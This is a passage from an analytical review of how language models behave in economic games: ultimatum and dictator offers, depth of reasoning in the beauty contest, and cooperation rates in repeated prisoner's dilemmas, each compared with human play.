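Acceptance thresholds also change between versions of a model. Xie and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-4 responded more like a selfish player than earlier versions, while Llama 3.1 405B demanded an even split. The evidence for a common threshold is therefore even weaker than the evidence for a common offer.

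### Changing the stake, the opponent and the wording

Two models with the same response rule should react in the same way when the situation changes. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how the share offered changes with each tenfold increase in the stake, and found that it commonly falls, but not for every model. The drop is 13 percentage points for the small Llama model, 9 for the large one, and 5 each for Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 32B. The share rises by 6 points for Gemma 3 and hardly changes for GPT-5 mini.

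In the Indian experiment, people's offers fell steadily over four stakes, from 24 percent of 20 rupees to 12 percent of 20,000. Polachek and colleagues found a similarly steady decline only in Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose offers were tiny throughout. GPT-5.1's offers also fell over these four stakes, from 50 to 42 percent, but rose to 48 percent at 200,000 rupees, a stake that no human subject faced.

In a rough test using the published averages, the models' choices show little tendency to rise and fall together across the five stakes. The average correlation between two models is 0.13 for ultimatum offers. For dictator gifts it is 0.08, leaving out DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing at any stake. Some pairs do look alike. In the dictator game, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both gave close to half at the smallest and largest stakes and much less at 2,000 rupees, and their correlation is 0.97. In the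 ultimatum game it is only 0.24. With five stakes and 36 pairs of models, one close match could easily be luck.

The opponent's identity matters more than the stake for some models. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 32B offered 27 points more to a person than to another AI on average, while Gemma 3 offered 24 points less. For DeepSeek, the effect of the opponent also depended on the stake. When it played for itself, its estimated offer to a person stayed at 50 percent at every stake, but its offer to another AI fell from 54 percent of $10 to 6 percent of $10,000, a difference that a test with only small sums would have missed.

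Offers also depended heavily on whether the model played for itself or advised a user. The effect was largest for the large Llama model, whose offers were about 72 points lower when it gave advice. The presence of a user may not explain the difference, because the advice prompts also begin by asking for help with "an economic problem". The other prompts don't contain that phrase, which alone could make a model answer more like a textbook.

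Some of Polachek and colleagues' prompts told the model that it already owned 493 rupees. Nine of the ten models offered less as a result, which was the most widely shared reaction in these experiments. The drop was about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 but only 1 or 2 for several others. In the Indian experiment, wealth had no significant effect on people's offers.

Personas can also move offers, as Guo's selfish and fair proposers showed. Polachek and colleagues tested a much smaller change. Their standard prompt began by telling the model to respond as a human, and a second version repeated that instruction just before the final request. The repetition raised average offers by about 30 points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4. It made no difference to GPT-5.1 and lowered Sonnet 4.5's offers by 7 points, to exactly 30 percent in all 1,500 cases.

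The reminder also brought the models' offers closer together. In estimates from the paper's regressions, seven of the ten average offers are between 30 and 46 percent with the reminder, and the coefficient of variation falls from 0.64 to about 0.42. Many of these models apparently have similar information about what people offer, but some use it only when the prompt includes the reminder.

Emotional cues have less uniform effects. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models played the dictator game for $5 to $15 with several wordings of the instructions. Inducing sadness made models that reasoned before answering give more, but the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent.

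### What the even split shows

The models still most often offer half when the prompt is plain and the sum is small. They may share a preference for equal outcomes. Half may also be a focal answer, one that stands out so much that players choose it for that reason alone, as two people who had to pick the same hour of the day might both say noon.

Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence for a preference. They assumed that a player gives its own payoff a weight b and the other player's payoff the weight 1 − b, and looked for the value of b that best explains the choices in all the games. In one version of their model, the player maximises

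(b√own + (1 − b)√other)².

A dictator with b = 0.5 would split 100 dollars evenly, and one with b = 0.6 would keep about 69 and give 31. The best fit was 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.6 for people, whose average gift is close to 31 percent. But in the version without square roots, a dictator with b = 0.5 is indifferent between all divisions, because the two payoffs always add up to 100. The weight is then consistent with the chatbots' choices but doesn't explain why they choose 50. Xie and colleagues also found that the weights fit some games much better than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less consistent across games than the human population, even though it consists of many different people.

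Models can also agree on what is fair without making the same offers. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked eleven models to judge whether given allocations were fair. The largest group followed proportionality, which requires that each person receive what they consider at least an equal share. When two people divide money, only an even split meets this standard. The smallest models barely distinguished between notions of fairness, and one reasoning model called proportional allocations fair only about half the time. Models give up no money when they judge someone else's division, even within the game, so their agreement on these judgments is weak evidence about their own offers.

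The rejection thresholds are evidence against the idea that a shared dislike of unequal outcomes produced the even offers, because models with that dislike should also respond similarly to unequal offers. Among Bin Tareaf's seven models that offered about half, Mistral 7B had a threshold of 50, Qwen3-14B had one of 25, and Qwen1.5-7B rejected nearly everything.

When some models abandon the even split, they also seem to be switching between ready-made answers more than weighing two people's interests. In every run as dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly a fifth of 2,000. At 20,000 rupees it gave 35 percent on average, which an equal mix of halves and fifths would produce. A stable preference for equality would not normally disappear at one stake and return at a larger one.

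The even split is therefore best understood as a common focal answer. Many models give it when nothing in the prompt suggests another number, but they differ in how they respond to an argument for selfishness, a larger sum or a different opponent. It isn't universal even under a plain prompt, since GPT-5 mini offered another AI only about 9 percent of $10. The evidence for this reading is indirect, because none of these experiments was designed to separate a focal answer from a preference for equality. One way to separate them would be to use odd sums in whole dollars, which *Sparks of Rationality* includes among its stakes. A dictator with $7 cannot give exactly half, but a model with a preference for equality should still give $3 or $4, while one that only repeats a familiar answer might not.

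## Depth of reasoning in the beauty contest

Zero is a familiar answer in the two-thirds beauty contest, as the even split is in the ultimatum game. A model's low guess may therefore come from working out what its opponents will choose or from reproducing the textbook solution.

### The ladder of guesses

The level-k model, the usual way to estimate depth of reasoning from a guess, starts with a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about others. The usual assumption is that level-0 players pick at random between 0 and 100, so their average guess is 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses two-thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses

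50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

The next guesses are 14.8, 9.9 and 6.6, and they approach zero without reaching it. The formula ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. With that effect included, the level-1 guess in a group of 18 would be 32.7. Solving the formula for k turns a guess into a level, so the human average of about 37 corresponds to a level of 0.8.

Level-k reasoning starts from 50, while the step-by-step elimination of dominated guesses starts from 100. A guess of 44.4 is therefore two steps down from 100 but only a third of a step down from 50.

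The level-k model assumes that even deep reasoners are naive about other players. A level-3 player believes that everyone else is at level 2. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels, in the same proportions as in the real population. Suppose a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. It expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

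Economists usually assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. The proportions of 40 and 60 percent follow from a Poisson distribution with an average level of 1.5. Under the same distribution, a level-3 player guesses 23.9, a level-4 player guesses 22.8, and even the deepest reasoner guesses above 22, because it expects many others to reason very little. So a guess of 22 could come from a player who reasons two steps and believes that everyone else reasons one, or from a player who reasons much further and believes that others reason to different depths.

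Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, connect the two models with one parameter, p. In their version, a level-k player gives opponents at level h a weight proportional to

pᵏ⁻ʰ × f(h),

where f(h) is the real share of players at that level. With p = 1, this is the cognitive hierarchy model. As p approaches zero, all the weight moves to the level just below the player's own, as in the level-k model. With p = 0.5, the level-2 player from the example would guess 25. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the parameter to describe players who see only part of the field, such as the nearest ranks on a leaderboard, and who take that part to be typical.

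### Guesses fell between 2023 and 2025 models

Early models reasoned at lower levels than people. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, analysed 150 one-shot contests among nine models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation, using data from EconArena, a platform on which models compete with each other. The highest permitted number varied at random up to 1,000, so Lu rescaled the guesses to a range of 0 to 100. One model produced no usable answers, and the averages of the other eight ranged from 38.9 for GPT-3.5 to 59.5 for Llama 2. Four models mostly chose 50. Lu concluded that the models reason at levels between 0 and 1.

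This conclusion depends on the starting point of 50. GPT-4's median guess was 44.4, exactly two steps down from 100. Lu calculates that the models' levels would be between 1 and 2.5 if they started from the highest permitted number.

High guesses could also be good ones. The eight average guesses have a mean of 47.7, so the winning target in a typical contest was about 32. GPT-3.5 had a median guess of 33.3 and earned the most, while a model that played the equilibrium would usually have lost.

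Models from 2024 and 2025 guessed much lower. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) repeated 16 human experiments with five models from four companies, running each one 50 times per model. The prompt described the opponents, for example as undergraduate students, and asked for a whole number and an explanation, without mentioning a prize. The models didn't play each other. The table shows the average guesses in two 18-player contests, with targets of two-thirds and half of the average. The implied levels are calculated from these averages, starting from 50.

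| Player | Guess, target two-thirds | Implied level | Guess, target half | Implied level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 0.8 | 27.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 2.0 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) summarises the models' result as a guess of around 18. The mean of the five averages for the two-thirds game is 15.6.

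The human averages imply nearly the same level in both games, but every model's implied level is lower when the target is half the average. If GPT-4o reasoned two steps in both games, its guess should have fallen from 22 to 12.5, but it fell only to 20.4. A level estimated in one version of the game may therefore be wrong for a version that differs only in its target.

Llama 4 Maverick's mean guess of 2.8 corresponds to a reasoning depth of 7.1, but the model may not have reasoned seven steps in any single run. Its guesses had a standard deviation of 7.2, so it probably chose zero or close to it in most runs and a much higher number in a few.

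The explanations also show that the models stopped reasoning at different points. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o classify all 800 explanations from each model. Llama 4 Maverick reasoned to zero or stated the equilibrium in 61 percent of its explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 2 percent and usually stopped after a few steps, while GPT-4o mini stopped after one step about half the time. A different classifier might sort some explanations differently, but it is unlikely to remove a gap as large as the one between Llama and Claude.

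### Model size and repeated play

Larger models in the same family tend to guess lower. When Alekseenko and colleagues gave the 18-player contest to older Llama models, the average guess fell from 53.0 for a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 17.7 for one with 405 billion, although the 8-billion model guessed higher than the 3-billion one.

Teo studied size more systematically, with six versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He tested each size at five temperatures, with two degrees of numerical compression, two kinds of training and three framings, for a total of 360 combinations. He concludes that size determines a model's level of reasoning and that this level stays the same from round to round. The evidence for both claims is weaker than such a large experiment would suggest.

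In the one-shot beauty contest, among four of the six model sizes, larger models guessed lower at three of the five temperatures. Four models would fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24, which matches Teo's p-value of 0.042, but this calculation leaves out the two sizes that don't fit the pattern. The 3-billion model guessed 0.9 on average under heavy compression and 44.5 under lighter compression. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. GPT-4's median guess in Lu's data was also 44.44. Both models may have ruled out bad guesses twice and then chosen the highest number left. That is a poor guess against opponents who choose at random, because the best reply is about 33.

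The claim about rounds comes from a different game, Teo's ten-round public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who cares only about its own tokens should contribute nothing. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Teo takes this as a sign that the models don't update their level of reasoning. However, a consistently generous player would also contribute steadily, so the result is weak evidence about depth of reasoning. Model size also had no significant effect on first-round contributions, where a difference in level should already be visible.

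The models in Lu's study played six rounds of the beauty contest and saw the results of up to three earlier rounds. By the last round, Claude 1, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all guessing close to zero, the equilibrium. Guesses can approach zero without reasoning becoming deeper. A player who always guesses two-thirds of the previous average reasons one step in every round, yet its guesses fall towards zero if others do the same. Measured against the previous average, the models' levels of reasoning stayed between 0 and 1.4.

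Whether guesses fall also depends on which models are playing. Ten copies of Google's PaLM kept guessing about 50 for five rounds, despite receiving the results of every round. When one copy of GPT-3.5 replaced one of the ten, both models' guesses fell. A model's behaviour in self-play can therefore be a bad guide to its behaviour in a group with even one different model.

### Why a guess does not reveal a level

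A player's guess depends on how far it can reason and how far it expects others to reason. If a player expects an average guess of 40, its best guess is about 27, even if it could reason a hundred steps further. A high guess can therefore be a correct reply to opponents who reason little.

Alekseenko and colleagues varied the description of the opponents in a 24-player contest. In one version, the opponents had low scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people question an intuitive but wrong answer. In the other, they had high scores. The models' average guesses were:

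| Model | Against low scorers | Against high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 30.4 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.1 | 0.5 |

These guesses correspond to less than two steps of reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Flash in one contest and about twelve in the other. A difference in the opponents it expected is a more plausible explanation than a difference in how well it could reason. But the prompt also told the models that they belonged to the same group as their opponents and had the same skills and intelligence. A model that guessed 0.4 may have expected clever opponents, or it may have been playing the part of a clever person. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed the description of the opponents and the model's own role together.

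A low guess is also ambiguous, because the model may be reproducing a memorised solution. Alekseenko and colleagues tried to disguise the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. Llama 4 Maverick's average guess in the 18-player contest fell from 2.8 to zero, which suggests that its low guesses didn't depend on familiar wording. But the new story kept the range of 0 to 100 and the target of two-thirds of the average, so the model may still have recognised the game.

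When the target changed from half the average guess to half the highest guess, all five models guessed higher, as they should, so they weren't just repeating a remembered number. Claude Sonnet 4's average guess rose from 13.7 to 34.9.

The models did much worse in the two-player contest, where a guess of zero cannot lose. Against first-year economics students, the five models' average guesses each differed by at most three points between the two-player and 18-player contests, and all were far above zero. The models never mentioned in their 500 explanations from the two-player contests that zero is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Llama 4 Maverick guessed 0.9 on average when the opponent came from the audience of an academic conference, so it mostly gave the right answer without explaining why it is right. In the original experiment with people, only 10 percent of students and 37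 percent of conference participants chose zero.

Even when a player's beliefs are clear, they may not determine a single best guess. If 17 opponents all guess 33.3, a guess of 22.2 wins, but so does 14.8, which the ladder assigns to a level-3 player. The prize is the same either way, so a player with level-2 beliefs has no reason to prefer the level-2 guess. *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses records of people's play to test models in the beauty contest. With these records, one can check whether a guess would have beaten real opponents without first assigning it a level.

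### Games in which each level chooses differently

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games that avoid some of these problems. In these games, level-k players choose a different action at each level, up to the highest level the experiment tests.

In some bargaining games, players at different levels of reasoning make the same choice. Suppose two players each claim part of $20 and receive their claims only if the total is at most $20. If a level-0 player claims $15, a level-1 player claims the remaining $5, and a level-2 player, who expects a claim of $5, also claims $15. An observer who sees a claim of $15 therefore cannot tell whether the player is at level 0 or level 2.

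The ladder in the beauty contest meets the condition, since all its guesses are different. Its main weaknesses are that the game is famous and the starting point is uncertain, so Zhang and Sarkar also changed the numbers and payoffs of known games and gave each game a natural choice for a player who doesn't think about others.

In their version of the 11–20 game, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for naming exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for naming exactly 1 less. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and names 70. A level-1 player names 68 and earns 92 points, a level-2 player names 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The other two-player games are an auction in which both sides pay their bids and a bargaining game that rewards slightly undercutting the opponent.

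In these games, a model could find most of the answers by continuing a simple number pattern. Zhang and Sarkar designed a fourth game to detect this. Five players sit in a ring and name numbers from 1 to 20. Each player scores the number it names, plus 10 points if that number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's and 3 points if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. Players at levels 0 to 3 name 20, 17, 14 and 11. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to name 11, so naming 8 would earn 18 points, naming 20 would earn 20, and naming 18 would earn 21. The level-4 player therefore names 18, while a model that only continues the pattern of subtracting 3 names 8.

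Four models played these games against opponents at levels 0 to 9, with 20 runs for each combination. In one condition, the prompt told the model how its opponent reasons, so the correct answer was always one level higher. The models chose exactly the right action this often, in percent:

| Model | 11–20 game | Auction | Bargaining | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
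| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 | 91.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 41.1 |

When the correct answer was above level 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one level short, though the individual steps it took were right. The prompts described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words and named the level directly from level 4 onwards, which is where the errors began. Claude may therefore have misunderstood how the named levels count rather than reached a limit on its reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth.

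In the other condition, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. Even when these choices contained little noise, accuracy varied greatly between games. The models were right 81 to 91 percent of the time in the 11–20 game, 55 to 66 percent in the ring game and 10 to 18 percent in the auction, where most errors were only one level off. In the bargaining game, no model was right more than 2.5 percent of the time. The models often identified level-0 opponents correctly but still reasoned several steps too far.

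Each model was more accurate in runs where it considered, in its written reasoning, what the opponent expected it to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 40 percent in these runs and 19 percent in the others. Easier cases may make both this reasoning and correct answers more likely, so the difference doesn't show that the reasoning improved accuracy.

### Does "limited depth" still describe current models?

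Lu's levels of 0 to 1 come from models from around 2023 and are out of date as a description of what current models can work out. In Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, three of the four models usually found the right action against opponents who themselves reasoned many steps, though Gemma 4 began to fail at levels 9 and 10.

It is much less clear how deeply current models reason when nobody tells them to. Zhang and Sarkar's prompt told the models that they were rational game-theory players and asked them to think step by step, so the experiment measured how deeply they can reason rather than how deeply they normally do. Zhang and Sarkar cite Kader and Lee (2024), who found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, took about three steps in two-person guessing games, while people took fewer than two. Affonso's strategic depth index includes some newer models,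 but it doesn't show what each model would guess in the beauty contest. None of the beauty contest experiments by Lu, Alekseenko and Teo includes a reasoning model released in 2026.

Deeper reasoning wouldn't necessarily make a model play better. The target against the students in Nagel's experiment was about 24.5. Of the models in Alekseenko and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini came closest, with an average guess of 22.2, and Llama 4 Maverick's average was the furthest away.

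A remembered solution is also little help in a game where every fixed choice can be beaten. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports three tournaments in which players divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by sending more trips there than the opponent. More than 200 people took part. The ten best strategies in each tournament came from people, even when the models submitted as many strategies as people did. The paper describes the models' strategies as simpler and more stereotyped. The top ten may exaggerate the gap, since a more varied group is more likely to produce exceptional strategies. Entries closed in November 2025, so the results don't cover newer models.

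### What models from different companies share

Models from different companies don't reason at the same level. In the 18-player contest against undergraduates, the five average guesses have a coefficient of variation of 0.45, about four times the value for Affonso's index. Some models' guesses also vary more than others', with standard deviations ranging from 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 7.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. About two-thirds of the variance across all 250 guesses comes from differences between the models' averages, so knowing which model is playing would considerably improve a prediction of its guess.

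The models are more clearly alike in how their guesses respond to the situation. Alekseenko and colleagues made six comparisons in which one version of the game should produce lower guesses, and all five models guessed lower in all six. In a rough test using the published averages for all 16 set-ups, the average correlation between two models is 0.56, compared with 0.13 for ultimatum offers across different stakes. The strongest correlation, 0.83, is between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which come from different companies. The two OpenAI models have a correlation of 0.68. Some of this likeness comes from the game itself, since people also guess lower when the target fraction is smaller or their opponents are cleverer. All five models fail to treat the two-player contest as a special case, but many people do too.

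All five models also seem to have learned the textbook solution. Each reasoned all the way to zero or stated the equilibrium in some of its explanations, though the share ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-4o mini to 61 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. The models still did not play alike, and the average guesses of these two in the contest against undergraduates were 19 points apart.

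## Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma provides the strongest evidence against uniform play. In the beauty contest, the models' guesses tend to rise and fall together, but in repeated dilemmas some models cooperate in most rounds and others almost never do. Early experiments had suggested more simply that language models are nicer than people.

### The early finding that models are nicer than people

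Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. This probability ranged from 0 to 1, and each model played 100 games at each value. The instructions told the models to earn as many points as possible in the long run, and the prompts showed them the last ten rounds.

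All three models tended not to defect first, which is what "nice" usually means in research on the dilemma. Their cooperation rates over the whole game were less alike:

- Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40 percent of the time, but its cooperation rose steeply once they did so 60 to 70 percent of the time.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated 20 to 40 percent of the time even with mostly hostile opponents, and didn't always cooperate even with one that never defected.
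- Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time with any opponent that sometimes defected, and nearly always with one that never did.

Llama 3's choices most resemble grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects. If the opponent cooperates 90 percent of the time, its first defection comes in round ten on average, so a strict grim trigger player would cooperate in only about a tenth of the 100 rounds. A low cooperation rate can therefore come from a player that starts by cooperating.

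Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models cooperate at least as much as a typical person. But their human benchmark comes from earlier experiments in which people played against other people, who could react to their choices. The models played against random opponents, which don't react, so defecting in every round earns the most points. A model's cooperation may therefore reflect generosity or a failure to infer that cooperating doesn't affect the opponent's choices.

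Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found larger differences. Their article appeared in 2025, but the models date from 2023 or earlier. Five models played ten-round dilemmas against each other and against three fixed programs. Mutual cooperation paid 8 points each and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector received 10 and a lone cooperator nothing. The models cooperated in the following percentage of rounds:

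| Model | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent defects only in round one | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| text-davinci-002 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| text-davinci-003 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, cooperated whatever the other player did, and Claude 2 nearly always defected. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a copy of itself, but if the other player defected once, in round one, it defected for the rest of the game. Text-davinci-003, also from OpenAI, exploited a program that always cooperated, yet cooperated in most rounds with one that always defected.

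Later studies also give mixed evidence on whether models play alike. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament with 240 classic strategies and found that they were nice and generous but retaliated when provoked. By contrast, The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes a study from King's College London and the University of Oxford that found clear differences between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study collected more than 30,000 decisions in seven tournaments, mostly from small or older models. The models were given only the probability that the game would end after each round, so they could not use backward induction from a known last round.

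### Cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent

In Affonso's 2026 data, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which is too wide a range to say that models in general cooperate more than people. Fourteen of the 25 models cooperated more often than the human average of 37 percent, and eleven less often. This comparison probably favours the models, because the human figure comes from one-shot games, while the models played repeated games, in which cooperating can raise a player's own score.

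These rates also pool ten games, although Affonso's main figure labels them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the games are versions of the dilemma with different payoffs. The others include three public goods games, a shared resource that players can exhaust, a restaurant bill that diners split equally and a bar that is only worth visiting if it isn't crowded. In the bar game, it isn't obvious which choice is cooperative. The dilemmas probably make up most of the trials for the nine frontier models, because the dilemma had thirteen fixed opponents and most other games had far fewer.

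The table shows how the rates changed from older to newer versions within each line of models, in percent:

| Line of models | Cooperation rate by version |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3; GPT-4.1: 38.5; GPT-5: 6.3 |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1; GPT-5: 1.5 |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3; Gemini 2.5: 28.5; Gemini 3: 56.8 |
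| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2; Gemini 3.1: 35.7 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5: 69.0; Claude 4.6: 70.9 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5: 70.4; Claude 4.6: 71.5 |

Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models. Affonso reports one decline from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, which mixes two sizes of model, but the table also shows a decline within each size. He describes GPT-5.4's rate of 48.4 percent as a partial recovery. However, GPT-5.4 is a larger model that played only against fixed programs, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3, which did the same, are better comparisons. Cooperation dropped from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3 and then rose with GPT-5.4, and the confidence intervals of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlap, so the data don't show a lasting decline in OpenAI's larger models.

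Google's Flash models moved in the opposite direction, from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Gemini 3 Pro reached nearly the same level, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 35.7 percent. These rates can change by 20 points or more between neighbouring versions, so they are a poor guide to later models. The newest models in the data are from early 2026.

The cooperation rates of Anthropic's four larger models are within 2.5 points of each other. Its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated only 39.8 percent of the time, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. Part of the difference comes from the opponents, because the other models Haiku played cooperated only half the time, compared with 72 percent for those Opus 4.6 played. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had not changed how it responded to cooperation, it would have cooperated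 about 51 percent of the time after the first round, compared with 68 percent for Opus, shrinking the gap from 32 points to 17.

Affonso calls the company that developed a model the dominant predictor of cooperation. In a rough calculation from the published averages, the company accounts for a little over a third of the variance in cooperation among the 22 models from companies with more than one model in the study. Most of the variance is between models from the same company, so knowing only that an agent runs on an OpenAI model is little help in predicting how often it will cooperate.

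Reasoning before answering made little difference to cooperation rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 percent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without it and 26.5 percent with it. A model's depth of reasoning in the beauty contest is therefore unlikely to predict whether it cooperates.

### How models respond to the other player's last move

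Affonso sorts the models into types by how often they cooperate after the other player has cooperated and after it has defected. The main text describes four types, and the supplement adds two weaker forms of reciprocity. One model of each type is shown here, with rates in percent:

| Type | Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
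| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Moderate reciprocator | DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Weak reciprocator | GPT-5.3 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 |

Most of the models are conditional cooperators to some degree. Of the 25 models, 24 cooperated more often after the other player cooperated than after it defected, though for GPT-5 Nano the difference is only about one percentage point. The models differ much more in how often they return cooperation than in how often they cooperate after a defection.

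Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like tit-for-tat. It cooperated in every first round and in 70.8 percent of second rounds. Tit-for-tat would cooperate in at most about 73 percent of second rounds against the same thirteen fixed opponents, because at least three of them open with a defection and one opens at random.

The two rates don't justify the label "grudge-holder". Tit-for-tat holds no grudge, but it also never cooperates right after a defection. It differs from grim trigger only when the opponent starts cooperating again, which Akata and colleagues tested with the program that defected once. The types are also not clearly separated. Affonso defines a grudge-holder as a model that cooperates more than 60 percent of the time after cooperation and less than 3 percent after defection. GPT-4.1, at 72.2 and 1.5 percent, fits this definition, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator.

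Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that cooperated more after its opponent defected. An opponent could exploit this by defecting. But the pattern could also result from pooling the ten games, if the model cooperates more in games where its opponents happen to defect more.

DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are another pair, like GPT-4.1 Mini and Ministral 14B, with similar average cooperation rates but different responses to the other player's moves. DeepSeek R1 cooperated 36.6 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7 percent, and in both cases the other player had cooperated in about 52 percent of the previous rounds. After a defection, however, DeepSeek R1 cooperated 22.8 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.4 percent.

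### The last round

Most of Affonso's cooperation games last ten rounds, and defecting in the last one carries no risk of retaliation. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, including the averages over all rounds:

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
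| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperate in most games in round ten, whereas only 10 to 20 percent of human subjects do. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates in more than half of its games up to round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-5 Nano defects from the start.

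The first round gives the cleanest comparison of how cooperative the models are, because there are no earlier moves by an opponent to respond to. In that round, the gap in cooperation rates between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is 98 percentage points, even larger than the gap between their averages.

Before the last round, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 respond to their opponents in much the same way. Gemini's published rate of cooperation after an opponent cooperates is 77.5 percent, but this includes round ten, which accounts for one in nine of its responses and in which it never cooperates. If its opponents cooperated about as often before round ten as before the other rounds, its rate in rounds two to nine was about 87 percent, not far from 92.8 percent for Opus. The same correction gives a cooperation rate of about 3 percent after an opponent defects, compared with 4.5 percent for Opus.

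Agreement between the models changes accordingly. Asked separately for a choice, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 would agree 87 percent of the time in round one but 43 percent in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano would agree about 15 percent of the time in round one and almost always in round ten.

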